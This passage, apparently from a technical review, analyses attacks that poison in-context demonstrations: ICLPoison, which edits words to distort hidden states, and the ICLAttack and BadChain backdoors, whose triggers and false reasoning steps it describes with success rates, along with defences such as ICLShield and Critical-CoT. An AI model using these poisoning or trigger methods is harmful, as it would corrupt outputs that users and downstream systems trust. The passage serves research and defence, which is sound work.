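| 2 | (0, 10) | (6, 8) | 0.63 | (10, 0) | 1.41 |
| 3 | (30, 40) | (40, 30) | 0.28 | (60, 80) | 0 |

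Edit B rotates the first two states by 90 degrees, but at layer 3 it only doubles the state's length, so the distance there is 0. The attacker picks edit A, whose smallest distance is 0.28, even though B has the larger average distance (0.94 against 0.52). The attack compares smallest distances because a disturbance that disappears at some layer may never reach the answer.

This objective does not include the model's answer. A hidden state can change direction substantially and still lead to the right label, so the attacker assumes that large changes are usually harmful.

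Taking the minimum over all layers may also unintentionally lead the search to mostly maximise the disturbance in early layers, whereas the research that inspired it points to intermediate ones. The final arrow is the same token in both prompts and enters the first layer as the same vector. Only attention to earlier positions can then make the two versions differ, and this difference has had little chance to build up in the early layers, so the smallest distance probably tends to come from there. He and colleagues do not report which layer usually sets the minimum.

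### Searching for the edits

ICLPoison comes in three versions. The first replaces five words with synonyms. To choose the words, it deletes each word in the text in turn and selects the five whose deletion most distorts the model's hidden states. It then tries a list of candidate synonyms for each and keeps the one that causes the most distortion. The second version follows the same procedure with single characters, which it can replace with letters, digits, punctuation marks or spaces. The third appends five tokens to the text. It starts with random tokens and goes through the positions one by one, trying every token in the model's vocabulary at each.

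This is a greedy search, which settles one change before moving on to the next. With ten candidates for each of five words, it tests 50 versions of a text instead of all 100,000 possible combinations, so it may miss the best one. It is still slow. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, making five changes to an example took an average of 197 seconds for characters, 343 for synonyms and 571 for added tokens. At that speed, poisoning 1,000 examples with synonyms would take about four days, though an attacker can do this in advance.

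Some of the replacements are loose synonyms at best. The candidates are a word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from which words occur together, and these neighbours can differ in meaning. In the published samples, "crude" oil became "coarse" oil and the "United" States became the "West" States. The SST2 sentences average only 14.8 tokens, so five replaced words can make up a third of a sentence or more.

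The attack doesn't change the labels, and for most tasks they should still fit the edited text. Cola, a dataset of sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable, is an exception because a misspelling or clumsy replacement can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, and its label wrong.

### Results on open models and GPT-4

He and colleagues tested six open models with 2.8 billion to about 7 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Besides SST2 and Cola, they used Emo (the emotion in a Twitter message), Poem (the sentiment of a line of verse) and AG (the topic of a news item). In the main tests, they poisoned the entire pool and put five demonstrations in each prompt. For the open models, they used the victim model itself to search for edits, which gives the attacker more knowledge than the threat model allows. For the GPT models, they used the open model Llama2-7B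 as the surrogate. As a baseline, they left the texts unchanged and replaced each label with a random one.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "poisoned" columns show the range across the three versions of the attack.

| Dataset (classes) | Llama2-7B, clean | Llama2-7B, random labels | Llama2-7B, poisoned | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, random labels | GPT-4, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
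| SST2 (2) | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5–26.8 | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5–86.1 |
| Cola (2) | 63.8 | 55.5 | 13.6–22.7 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 69.6–75.8 |
| Poem (3) | 62.9 | 51.4 | 17.2–23.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7–60.9 |
| Emo (4) | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9–17.5 | 84.9 | 81.7 | 78.1–80.9 |
| AG (4) | 73.2 | 57.0 | 11.9–19.4 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.1–84.7 |

Llama2-7B's performance collapsed on every task. The attack worked even on the longer AG texts, which average 62.4 tokens, although five changes affect only a small part of each. Random labels did far less damage, partly because models already learned such tasks in pretraining and need the demonstrations mainly for the format. Still, most open-model results fell by 7 points or more with random labels, although the paper puts the loss at under 7. Llama2-7B lost 29.5 points on Emo.

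GPT-4 lost an average of 10.3 points across the five datasets and the attack's three versions, compared with 4.2 points from random labels. Character changes were the most harmful version on two of the datasets, by 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the least harmful on the other three, although the paper describes GPT-4 as particularly susceptible to them.

The poison also transferred between open models. SST2 demonstrations crafted on Llama2-7B lowered the other five open models' accuracy by 38 to 60 points, so GPT-4 probably didn't do better merely because the attacker had to use a surrogate. He and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack better, but among the open models the smallest, Pythia-2.8B, lost the least accuracy on SST2. GPT-4 differs from these models in both training and size, so the comparison can't show which of the two protects it.

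The template and the number of demonstrations made little difference. When the attack used synonyms on SST2, accuracy was between 17.9% and 18.5% under three templates, and between 14.3% and 19.3% with three, five or seven demonstrations. An attacker who doesn't know these details therefore seems to be at little disadvantage.

### Poisoning part of the pool

An attacker will rarely control every example in a pool. He and colleagues therefore mixed poisoned and clean SST2 examples and measured the accuracy of Llama2-7B. If the user draws five demonstrations at random from a large pool with a share r of poisoned examples, the probability that at least one is poisoned is

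1 − (1 − r)⁵

At a poison rate of 10%, this comes to 41%. The table sets the probability beside the measured accuracy (all figures in per cent):

| Share poisoned | Prompts with at least one poisoned demonstration | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 10 | 41 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 73.2 |
| 20 | 67 | 67.1 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| 50 | 97 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
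| 100 | 100 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

A poison rate of 10% thus lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 points, while the same share of random labels lowered it by half a point. The drop was larger on the prompts that contained poison. If the 59% of prompts without poison kept their accuracy of 88.6%, the poisoned prompts must have averaged about 57% with synonyms, 61% with changed characters and 51% with added tokens. Four fifths of the poisoned prompts contain exactly one poisoned demonstration, so a single one among four clean ones appears to reduce accuracy substantially.

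A small amount of poison also does disproportionate damage. Five demonstrations poisoned with synonyms caused a loss of 70.1 points, or 14 each if the damage were proportional to their number. At a 10% poison rate, a prompt contains half a poisoned demonstration on average, so the expected loss would be 7 points, but the measured loss was 13. The Bayesian account of in-context learning allows for this if the poison strongly favours a rival task, but it is not obvious what that task would be here, since the poisoned reviews still have their correct labels.

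### Filters and paraphrasing

A defender might try to remove suspicious demonstrations before the model reads them, using a perplexity filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. He and colleagues measure perplexity as the average negative log-probability per token, so higher scores mean less probable text. With Llama2-7B, clean SST2 sentences averaged 5.48. The average rose to 6.66 when the attack substituted synonyms, 7.45 when it changed characters and 7.75 when it added tokens.

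The study gives only these averages, without a threshold or a detection rate, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose the reported margin of 1.16 for clean SST2 text describes the spread between sentences, and the scores follow a bell curve. A filter strict enough to catch half of the sentences with synonyms would then also reject about 15% of the clean ones, while a filter that catches half of the sentences with added tokens would reject only 2 to 3% of the clean ones.

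Results from grammar checkers were similar. Grammarly's error rate was nearly the same for clean text and text with synonym replacements (4.89 and 5.04), but more than twice as high for the other two versions. An automatic typo corrector helped surprisingly little against character changes, raising accuracy on SST2 from 26.8% to 35.8%.

Another defence is to paraphrase every demonstration to try to remove the poison. He and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B, using GPT-4 to paraphrase. On SST2, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 80.2% for added tokens and from 26.8% to 60.2% for changed characters, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% for synonyms. Paraphrasing clean demonstrations lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.1% on SST2 and from 73.2% to 70.6% on AG, but raised it slightly on the other three datasets. On all five datasets, paraphrasing worked much better against added tokens than against synonyms.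 Compared with paraphrased clean text, accuracy was still 3 to 9 points lower with added tokens and 29 to 35 points lower with synonyms.

A paraphraser drops added tokens because they are irrelevant to the sentence, but it keeps a replaced word because the word is part of the sentence's meaning. In one published sample, the paraphrase changed the sentence structure but still contained the altered phrase "coarse oil".

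The search tunes its edits to the exact tokens of a text, and paraphrasing should destroy most of that tuning. The harm that remains presumably comes from the changed meaning, which any careless replacement of words might produce. But the size of this harm is puzzling. Paraphrased reviews with random labels gave an accuracy of 85.4%, while paraphrased reviews with slightly odd wording and correct labels gave 52.1%. The study does not explain why odd wording should be so much worse than random labels.

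### Accuracy below chance

A model that can no longer tell two classes apart should still be right about half the time on balanced data, even if it always gives the same answer. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses gradients to choose extra tokens for the demonstrations. With eight attacked demonstrations, the newest model tested labelled every SST2 review "positive".

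ICLPoison reduced accuracy to between 9.6% and 26.8% across six open models, five datasets and three versions of the attack, below what random guessing among the labels would give. On SST2, Llama2-7B's accuracy was 70.1%, 52.9%, 39.1%, 26.4% and 18.5% with one to five synonyms per demonstration. Each added synonym lowered accuracy by less than the one before.

The objective counts a change in any direction equally and contains no information about labels. It therefore gives no reason to expect the poisoned demonstrations to make the model systematically choose the wrong label, though that is one possible explanation.

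More likely, many of the outputs were not valid labels. According to a footnote, each model used its default generation settings, so it could write any text. The paper does not give the rule for matching this text to the labels. Under a strict rule, an output would be marked wrong if the model wrote "bad" instead of "negative" or continued the review. If the valid labels were right half the time, an accuracy of 18.5% would mean only 37% of outputs contained a valid label.

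An independent attack with stricter scoring supports this reading. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, also changed words and characters in demonstrations, but they counted the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so invalid answers were impossible. They searched for edits that directly lowered the probability of the correct label on 15 sample queries, then tested the edited demonstrations on other queries. With eight demonstrations, the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of Llama2-7B, fell from 93.7% to 55.3% on SST2. With one or four demonstrations, it also ended between 55% and 57%.

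Accuracy fell well below 50% only when Wang and colleagues tuned the demonstrations to each query separately, knowing its correct answer. With eight demonstrations tuned this way, accuracy dropped to 40.2%. ICLPoison appears far stronger, although its search uses neither the real queries nor their answers. A difference in scoring would explain much of the gap.

One ablation fits this explanation less easily. When He and colleagues tested the attack with contextual calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards certain labels, accuracy was still only 19.2%. Calibration usually adjusts the probabilities of the permitted labels and picks the highest, which again rules out invalid answers. If they used it this way, the model chose the wrong one of two labels about four times out of five. The paper does not describe how they combined calibration with free generation, so the result could reflect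 either a real reversal or the same scoring problem.

If most of the lost accuracy comes from invalid answers, a user could notice the attack at once and undo much of the damage by restricting the model to the permitted labels. A model that confidently returns wrong labels is more dangerous. Publishing the raw outputs, or just the share that contained a valid label, would show how much of the loss came from each kind of error.

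### Missing controls

The paper concludes that distorted hidden states can seriously compromise in-context learning. Supporting this would require showing that edits chosen to distort hidden states do more harm than arbitrary edits of the same size. The paper compares its attack only with clean text and with random labels, which change a different part of the demonstration. It does not test five random synonyms, characters or tokens.

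Wang and colleagues report something close to this control. They tuned demonstrations to one query and then placed them before other queries. On SST2 with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 71.4%. With a single demonstration it rose from 66.6% to 72.0%, and on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it hardly changed. Edits that are not tuned to the query at hand can therefore lower accuracy by more than 20 points or not lower it at all. These edits were not random, however, because the search had chosen them to cause an error on at least one query.

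The missing control matters more for GPT-4, because its losses were smaller. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to the wording of their prompts, found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest tested models by several points. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm. These edits were applied to prompts in general rather than specifically to demonstrations, and they weren't optimised against a model. Some of GPT-4's average loss of 10 points may therefore come from ordinary sensitivity to untidy text. A loss of 70 points in Llama2-7B is much too large to explain this way, but its size depends on the unexplained scoring.

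He et al. write that substituting synonyms and adding tokens work better than changing characters because they distort the hidden states more, but they don't report measured distortions for the three versions.

Two experiments could test the claim. One would restore the clean hidden state at a single layer of a poisoned run, with a state from an unrelated prompt as the control. The other would compare word replacements that maximise the distortion with an equal number that minimise it, matched for fluency and closeness of meaning. If both sets reduced accuracy equally, the hidden-state objective would not be making the attack more effective. The study shows that a search guided by hidden states finds damaging edits, but not that the damage depends on this guidance.

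### Newer models

All the models in the study are several generations old, and ICLPoison appears not to have been independently replicated on a model from 2025 or 2026. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues report a drop of "up to" 10% for GPT-4, but the largest drop in the original tables is 16.2 points.

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) present their work as an extension of ICLPoison to tweets about a respiratory virus. They replaced words with random synonyms or inserted negations, without using hidden states to choose the changes, and reported that up to 67% of predicted labels flipped. But they state in their methods section that a placeholder function simulated the model's predictions. Two independent random guesses among three equally likely labels differ two thirds of the time, so a flip rate of about 67% would be expected without any attack. Accuracy rose slightly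 under the poisoning, from 33.4% to 36.9%. The study therefore provides no evidence about ICLPoison or about the defence it tests, a filter based on spectral signatures (statistical outliers among the examples).

The closest test on a newer model comes from Zhou and colleagues, who added Llama 3.1-8B in a 2025 revision of their paper. As a comparison for their own attack, they changed words and characters in the demonstrations with TextAttack, the toolkit that Wang and colleagues had used. On SST2, this lowered the model's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative reviews, by 4.5 to 9.3 points, depending on the number of demonstrations. The same method lowered the older LLaMA-13B's accuracy by less than half a point with eight demonstrations, so the small loss does not show that newer models are more robust. Because the method does not search for changes in hidden states, the result also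 does not show how Llama 3.1-8B would respond to ICLPoison.

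## Demonstrations that carry a hidden trigger

ICLPoison lowers a model's accuracy on every query, so its victims may soon notice it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model still answers ordinary queries well. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, 2024) planted such a backdoor through demonstrations alone, without changing any weights or mislabelling any text.

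### ICLAttack

ICLAttack assumes that a company builds a classifier by placing demonstrations in front of each query. Users can submit only queries, but the attacker can edit the demonstrations. If the classifier is a spam filter, for example, an attacker who has tampered with its demonstrations can later add the trigger to their own spam, and the filter will let it through.

On the SST2 film reviews, the attacker wants the model to label every review that contains a trigger sentence "negative". The prompt contains about 12 demonstrations, and the attacker adds the same irrelevant sentence to the end of four to six of the negative ones. Their labels are still correct, so a person who checks them will find no mistake. But in this prompt the added sentence appears only in negative reviews, so the model may learn to rely on it.

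A second version of the attack puts the trigger in the prompt format. The attacker changes the phrase that joins a review to its label, both in some negative demonstrations and after the query, but leaves the user's text unchanged. An attacker who controls the text around every query could probably steer the model more simply with an instruction, though an altered phrase is less noticeable.

The table gives results on SST2 in per cent. Attack success is the share of triggered positive reviews that the model labelled negative.

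| Model | Accuracy, clean demonstrations | Accuracy on clean queries, poisoned examples | Attack success, poisoned examples | Attack success, poisoned format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.9 | 88.0 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.2 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.9 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 89.6 |
| OPT-66B | 92.9 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 81.9 |
| Falcon-180B | 93.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 80.8 |

Results were similar for detecting offensive tweets and for sorting news by topic. Across the three tasks, attack success on the OPT models averaged 95.0%. These are open models from 2021 to 2023, far weaker than current ones.

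The trigger sentence has almost no effect by itself. When the demonstrations were clean, three OPT models labelled only 1.0 to 2.6% of positive reviews containing the trigger as negative, so the attack's effect comes from the poisoned demonstrations.

The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger's position. On OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the trigger sentence came at the end of both the demonstrations and the query, 36.2% when it came at the start of both, and 19.8% when its position was random. If the model had learned a rule such as "this sentence means negative", the rule should have worked just as well at the start. A trigger at the end comes directly before the label, so the last words before the answer are the same in the query as in the poisoned demonstrations. Induction heads would copy the attacker's label in this situation, although Zhao and colleagues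 did not look inside the models.

The attack is also less reliable than the table suggests. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, reran it and measured a success rate of 33.7% for GPT-Neo-2.7B on SST2, compared with 97.9% in the original study. For GPT-J-6B on news topics, they measured 26.3%, compared with 94.4% originally. The choice of demonstrations probably accounts for some of the gap, since Zhao and colleagues list it among the factors that affect their attack.

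The only test on GPT-4 was a summarising task, in which the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. The attack added biased instructions and changed the answers in the demonstrations, so the result does not show that poisoned demonstrations with correct labels work on GPT-4.

### BadChain

Many prompts ask a model to reason in steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and their demonstrations include such steps. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a poisoned demonstration contains a question with a trigger, the correct reasoning, one false step and the wrong answer that follows from it. The false step multiplies the correct result by a fixed number in arithmetic, and changes the answer to the next letter in multiple-choice questions.

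The attack's average success rate across six reasoning benchmarks was 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 76.6% on Llama2, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. These figures count an attack as successful if the false step appears in the model's reasoning. The final answer matches the attacker's target less often, because the model must first solve the problem correctly. On the competition problems of MATH, one version of the attack made GPT-4 include the false step 82.4% of the time and give the target answer 47.1% of the time.

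The false step is essential. When Xiang and colleagues changed the answers in the demonstrations but left out the step, success never exceeded 18.3%.

BadChain still works on newer open models. *Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi et al., 2025) measured success rates of 63 to 90% on Qwen3-8B and 28 to 47% on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, depending on the task. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports rates above 80% on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B.

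ICLAttack, by contrast, hardly works on stronger models. Ren and colleagues measured success rates of 6 to 12% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The demonstrations may explain the difference. In ICLAttack, every review that contains the trigger really is negative, so the prompt gives no example of the trigger overriding a review's meaning. A BadChain demonstration shows the override explicitly, and a model that is good at following demonstrated procedures will follow this one too.

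### An honest task and an attack task

Ren and colleagues propose a mechanism for both attacks, which they call the dual-learning hypothesis. They start from the latent-concept theory of Xie and colleagues, and suggest that poisoned demonstrations lead a model to infer two concepts: the honest task H and an attack task A. The average over concepts then has only two terms:

p(answer | demonstrations, query) = p(answer | H, query) · p(H | demonstrations, query) + p(answer | A, query) · p(A | demonstrations, query)

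They assume that on a triggered query the honest task always gives the correct answer and the attack task always gives the attacker's. The probability of the attacker's answer is then simply the model's belief in A as a share of its belief in both tasks:

attack success = 1 / (1 + r), where r = p(H | demonstrations, query) / p(A | demonstrations, query)

The ratio r can differ from query to query. Ren and colleagues replace it with a ratio R that depends only on the demonstrations, and derive the bound

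attack success ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = p(H | demonstrations) / p(A | demonstrations)

If the demonstrations are independent of one another given the task, Bayes' theorem splits R into three factors. With m poisoned and n clean demonstrations,

R = prior ratio × (poisoned factor)^m × (clean factor)^n

The prior ratio is how much more plausible the honest task is before the model reads any demonstrations. The other two factors measure how well each task explains a demonstration's label:

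poisoned factor = p(attacker's label | triggered text, H) / p(attacker's label | triggered text, A)

clean factor = p(correct label | clean text, H) / p(correct label | clean text, A)

In an invented example, suppose the honest task starts out ten times as plausible as the attack task, two poisoned demonstrations have a factor of 0.05 each, and four clean ones have a factor of 1.25 each. Then R = 10 × 0.05² × 1.25⁴ ≈ 0.06, and the bound on attack success is 0.94.

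A defender can't change the prior or remove poison that nobody has identified, but can add clean demonstrations. Adding eight ordinary ones raises R to about 0.36 and lowers the bound to 0.73. Eight that resemble the trigger would lower it much further. The attack task tends to predict the attacker's label for such texts, so a correct label is stronger evidence against that task. If the factor for each demonstration rises to 2, R becomes 15.6 and the bound falls to 0.06.

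### ICLShield

ICLShield, the defence that Ren and colleagues build on this formula, adds clean demonstrations to the suspect prompt, choosing ones with a high clean factor. It has to work when the defender doesn't know the trigger or which demonstrations are poisoned.

ICLShield picks half of the new demonstrations by similarity. It uses the model to turn the suspect demonstrations and each text in a clean dataset into vectors, then takes the texts with the highest cosine similarity to the suspect demonstrations. Because the suspect demonstrations contain the trigger, the chosen texts should resemble the trigger to some degree. ICLShield picks the other half by confidence, taking the texts for which the model, given the suspect prompt, assigns the highest probability to the correct label. Adding six demonstrations gave a good balance between protection and prompt length.

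The main tests cover 11 open models. Ren and colleagues used ONION and back-translation as baselines. ONION deletes words that make a text improbable, while back-translation translates a text into another language and back to break up the trigger. The table shows results against ICLAttack on SST2 as percentages.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | ONION | Back-translation | ICLShield | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ICLShield |
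|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 92.2 | 98.1 | 82.3 | 36.0 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 33.7 | 23.8 | 39.3 | 18.3 | 77.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 71.7 | 71.7 | 60.1 | 19.6 | 89.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.5 | 98.4 | 89.6 | 38.4 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 30.4 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| OPT-13B | 93.2 | 95.6 | 77.6 | 36.4 | 93.5 | 84.5 |
| OPT-30B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 35.2 | 88.0 | 85.6 |
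| OPT-66B | 100.0 | 97.9 | 95.9 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 68.6 |
| MPT-7B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 46.5 | 88.1 | 82.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 93.3 | 84.5 | 66.6 | 33.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 47.6 | 60.1 | 41.8 | 17.2 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

The ICLShield defense reduced average attack success from 84.5% to 35.2%. Back-translation reduced it only to 75.2%, and ONION left it almost unchanged at 84.4%.

The defence reduced accuracy more on news topics. It cut attack success there to between 7 and 15% on the four models tested, but their average accuracy on clean queries fell 12 points, from 70.7% to 58.5%.

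ICLShield lowered BadChain's rate of false steps on grade-school arithmetic from 86.3% to 14.9% on Llama2-7B, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% on Llama3-8B. With the defense, Llama3-8B still gave the attacker's intended final answer nearly half the time.

Ren and colleagues could not get the vectors and probabilities that the selection needs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they used demonstrations chosen with open models. Attack success on SST2 fell from 6.9% to 3.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 7.2% to 3.9% on GPT-4o. On news topics, it fell from 5.6% to 0.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 11.8% to 2.3% on GPT-4o. These are large relative reductions, but the attacks rarely succeeded even without the defense. GPT-3.5 misclassified 4.7% of SST2 reviews without any trigger, so many of the attacks counted as successful on that model may have been ordinary mistakes.

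Which demonstrations are added matters more than how many. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, adding six demonstrations chosen by ICLShield left the attack success rate 51 percentage points lower than adding six chosen at random. Selecting demonstrations by similarity alone gave an attack success rate of 43.9%, selecting by confidence alone gave 38.5%, and combining the two gave 36.0%.

According to the formula, similarity should have a larger effect than confidence. Higher confidence raises the numerator of the clean factor, which can't exceed 1, so going from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the factor by only 1.25. Similarity lowers the denominator, which can fall towards zero. The difference between 43.9% and 38.5% does not support the theory, though it is weak evidence because it comes from one small model.

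Label imbalance could be a simpler explanation for part of the defence's success. If most of the added demonstrations were positive reviews, the model might lean towards "positive" on every query. Attack success would then fall whether or not the model had inferred an attack task. Clean accuracy would also fall, as it did on most models. Ren and colleagues do not report which labels the added demonstrations had. Repeating the test with equal numbers of each label would show whether imbalance contributed.

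### Correct labels and the poisoned factor

The theory has a more basic difficulty with ICLAttack. The worked example gave each poisoned demonstration a factor of 0.05, which assumes that the honest task predicts the demonstration's label badly. This fits BadChain, where the answers are wrong, but the labels in ICLAttack are correct. A negative review with an irrelevant sentence at the end is still negative, so the honest task predicts its label about as well as the attack task does, and the factor is close to 1.

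With a factor of 1 and the other numbers unchanged, R would be about 24 and attack success could not exceed 4%, but the measured rate on OPT-6.7B was 99.8%. The theory could explain this rate only if the prior strongly favoured the attack task or the clean demonstrations supported it, and neither seems likely. Together with the effect of the trigger's position, this suggests that the smaller models match the words near the label rather than compare two explanations of the whole prompt.

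Wrong labels cause the opposite problem if one takes the assumption about outputs literally. An honest task that always gives the correct answer never gives a false one, so the poisoned factor is 0. A single false demonstration would then make R zero, and no number of clean ones could raise it. ICLShield does weaken BadChain, so the assumption cannot hold literally, and each task can at most make its answer likely.

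Models sometimes perform the attack task even without the trigger. In one test by Ren and colleagues, poisoned demonstrations taught GPT-Neo-1.3B to refuse requests containing the trigger. It refused 90.5% of them, but also 71.5% of requests without the trigger.

The clean factor depends on what exactly the attack task is. A successful backdoor leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so a natural description of it is "classify by sentiment, unless the trigger is present". This rule and the honest one predict the same label for every text without the trigger. The clean factor is then exactly 1, and ordinary clean demonstrations achieve nothing. (In fine-tuning, they can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found.)

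Adding clean demonstrations seems to weaken ICLAttack only slightly. Zhao and colleagues tested an earlier defence from *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for models with a backdoor in their weights. It adds clean demonstrations of the same task but does not choose them to resemble the trigger. The attack's average success rate on five OPT models fell from 94.3% to 83.7%.

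Nobody seems to have tested one prediction of the formula. If attack success s equals 1/(1 + R), then log((1 − s)/s) equals log R, which should rise by a fixed amount with each clean demonstration of a given kind and fall by a fixed amount with each poisoned one. Plotting log((1 − s)/s) against the numbers of clean and poisoned demonstrations would test the theory much more directly than showing that a defence based on it works.

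### Does the bound hold?

To remove the query from the formula, Ren and colleagues assume that the probabilities the model assigns to the two tasks vary independently from query to query. This can't be right if there are only two tasks, because the probabilities then sum to one, so when one rises the other falls. The mistake is harmless because the inequality they need at that step holds in this case too.

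The main problem is that the proof next shows that r, averaged over queries, is at least R, and concludes that attack success is at most 1/(1 + R). This doesn't follow, because a lower bound on the average of r doesn't bound r on each query. Suppose R is 1 and the model's belief in the attack task is 0.9 on half of the queries and 0.1 on the other half. The average of r is then about 4.6, which is above R, so the proof would limit attack success to 0.5. But on half of the queries, the attack succeeds with probability 0.9.

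If each of the two tasks fixes the output and queries are drawn as the proof assumes, 1/(1 + R) is the average attack success, so some queries must exceed it whenever success differs between queries. The average may be higher in a real attack, because the proof assumes that queries are independent of the demonstrations, whereas the attacker puts the same trigger in both. Seeing the trigger in the query may raise the probability the model assigns to the attack task. A defender therefore shouldn't treat 0.06 as a guarantee, though the formula can still indicate which changes to a prompt should help.

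### Evidence for two tasks

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues compare poisoned demonstrations with written instructions on one small model, OPT-1.3B. One instruction is to classify sentiment, and another is to answer "negative" whenever the trigger appears. For both clean and triggered positive reviews, the instructions produced output probabilities similar to those under the poisoned demonstrations. A model that had learned a single conditional rule, or merely copied labels that follow the trigger, could produce the same outputs, so the similarity does not show that the model represents two tasks internally.

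When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger in a BadChain prompt, it usually described the extra operation correctly and added that the operation would not apply in normal circumstances. When the demonstrations lacked the false step, its interpretation gave the trigger no significant role. A model's explanation need not match the process that produced its answer, but GPT-4 could evidently distinguish the normal procedure from the attacker's. Defenders can't use this question to detect the attack, because they don't know which phrase to ask about.

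There is better evidence that models can perform several tasks at once when no attacker is involved. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mixed demonstrations of different tasks in one prompt, such as naming a country's capital and naming its continent. Models including Llama-3 70B gave substantial probability to the correct answers for at least two of the tasks. A small model trained only on single-task prompts did the same, and the probabilities it gave to the tasks' answers followed each task's share of the demonstrations.

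Xiong and colleagues also studied task vectors, which represent a task inside the model much as function vectors do. In Llama-3 8B, the vector for a mixed prompt lay between those for the separate tasks. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model assigned probability to both answers, but it assigned more to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt. Averaging therefore explains only part of the behaviour, and they call the picture of a weighted sum over tasks an over-simplification.

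These mixed tasks compete on every query, whereas in a backdoor one task must take over when the trigger appears. Xiong and colleagues did not test tasks that depend on a trigger. Their experiment could be extended by extracting an attack vector from poisoned prompts and removing it when a query contains the trigger. If this restored the correct answers and left ordinary queries unaffected, the case for a separate attack task would be much stronger.

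### Clean examples and extra poison

ICLShield needs a pool of labelled examples of the same task that the attacker has not touched. A defender who has one could instead discard the suspect demonstrations and use only clean ones, which would work better on OPT-6.7B. With clean demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.6% and an accuracy of 91.2%, while ICLShield left them at 30.4% and 86.3%. Adding clean examples therefore makes sense only if the defender must keep the suspect demonstrations, perhaps because a customer supplied them.

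Other defences need no such pool. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, describes UniGuardian, which removes parts of a prompt and flags the prompt if the output changes sharply. Xiang and colleagues tried shuffling all the words in the demonstrations' reasoning steps. On grade-school arithmetic, this cut BadChain's success on GPT-4 from 97.0% to 0.4%, but it also cut accuracy with clean demonstrations from 91.2% to 53.5%.

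An attacker can also respond to ICLShield by adding more poisoned demonstrations. In the worked example, eight well-chosen clean demonstrations raised R to 15.6. Two more poisoned ones, each with a factor of 0.05, would lower R to 0.04 again and return the bound to 0.96. To cancel one poisoned demonstration of this strength, the defender needs five clean ones with a factor of 2, or 14 with a factor of 1.25. Ren and colleagues varied the number of clean demonstrations but not the number of poisoned ones, and they did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

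Truong and Le argue that an attacker who controls the prompt can remove or override any defence placed in it, so they train the model instead. Their method, Critical-CoT, first uses poisoned prompts paired with answers that point out the false step and ignore it, then uses preferred and rejected answers to teach the model not to raise false alarms. The second stage reduced the share of clean inputs that GPT-OSS-20B flagged as poisoned from 13.4% to 1.0%.

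About 1,000 training examples were enough to lower BadChain's success rate from above 80% to below 1% on GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and LLaMA-2-13B, and accuracy on clean arithmetic problems fell by about two points at most. Xue and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B by only one to four points.

Truong and Le tested triggers that the model had not seen in training. Models trained on arithmetic also detected most false steps in multiple-choice questions, as did models trained on multiple-choice questions when tested on arithmetic. But all the triggers were particular words or symbols. A backdoor that responds to a topic or to the user's intention would not need an odd phrase that the model could detect, and Truong and Le leave such triggers to future work.

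## How wrong demonstrations take effect inside a language model

An attacker who can edit demonstrations can make them false by changing their labels, with no need for a trigger or a search for damaging words. The first large test of wrong labels suggested that they do little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 demonstrations per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. But in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, marking positive reviews as negative and vice versa. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across six tasks.

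### Random labels and flipped labels

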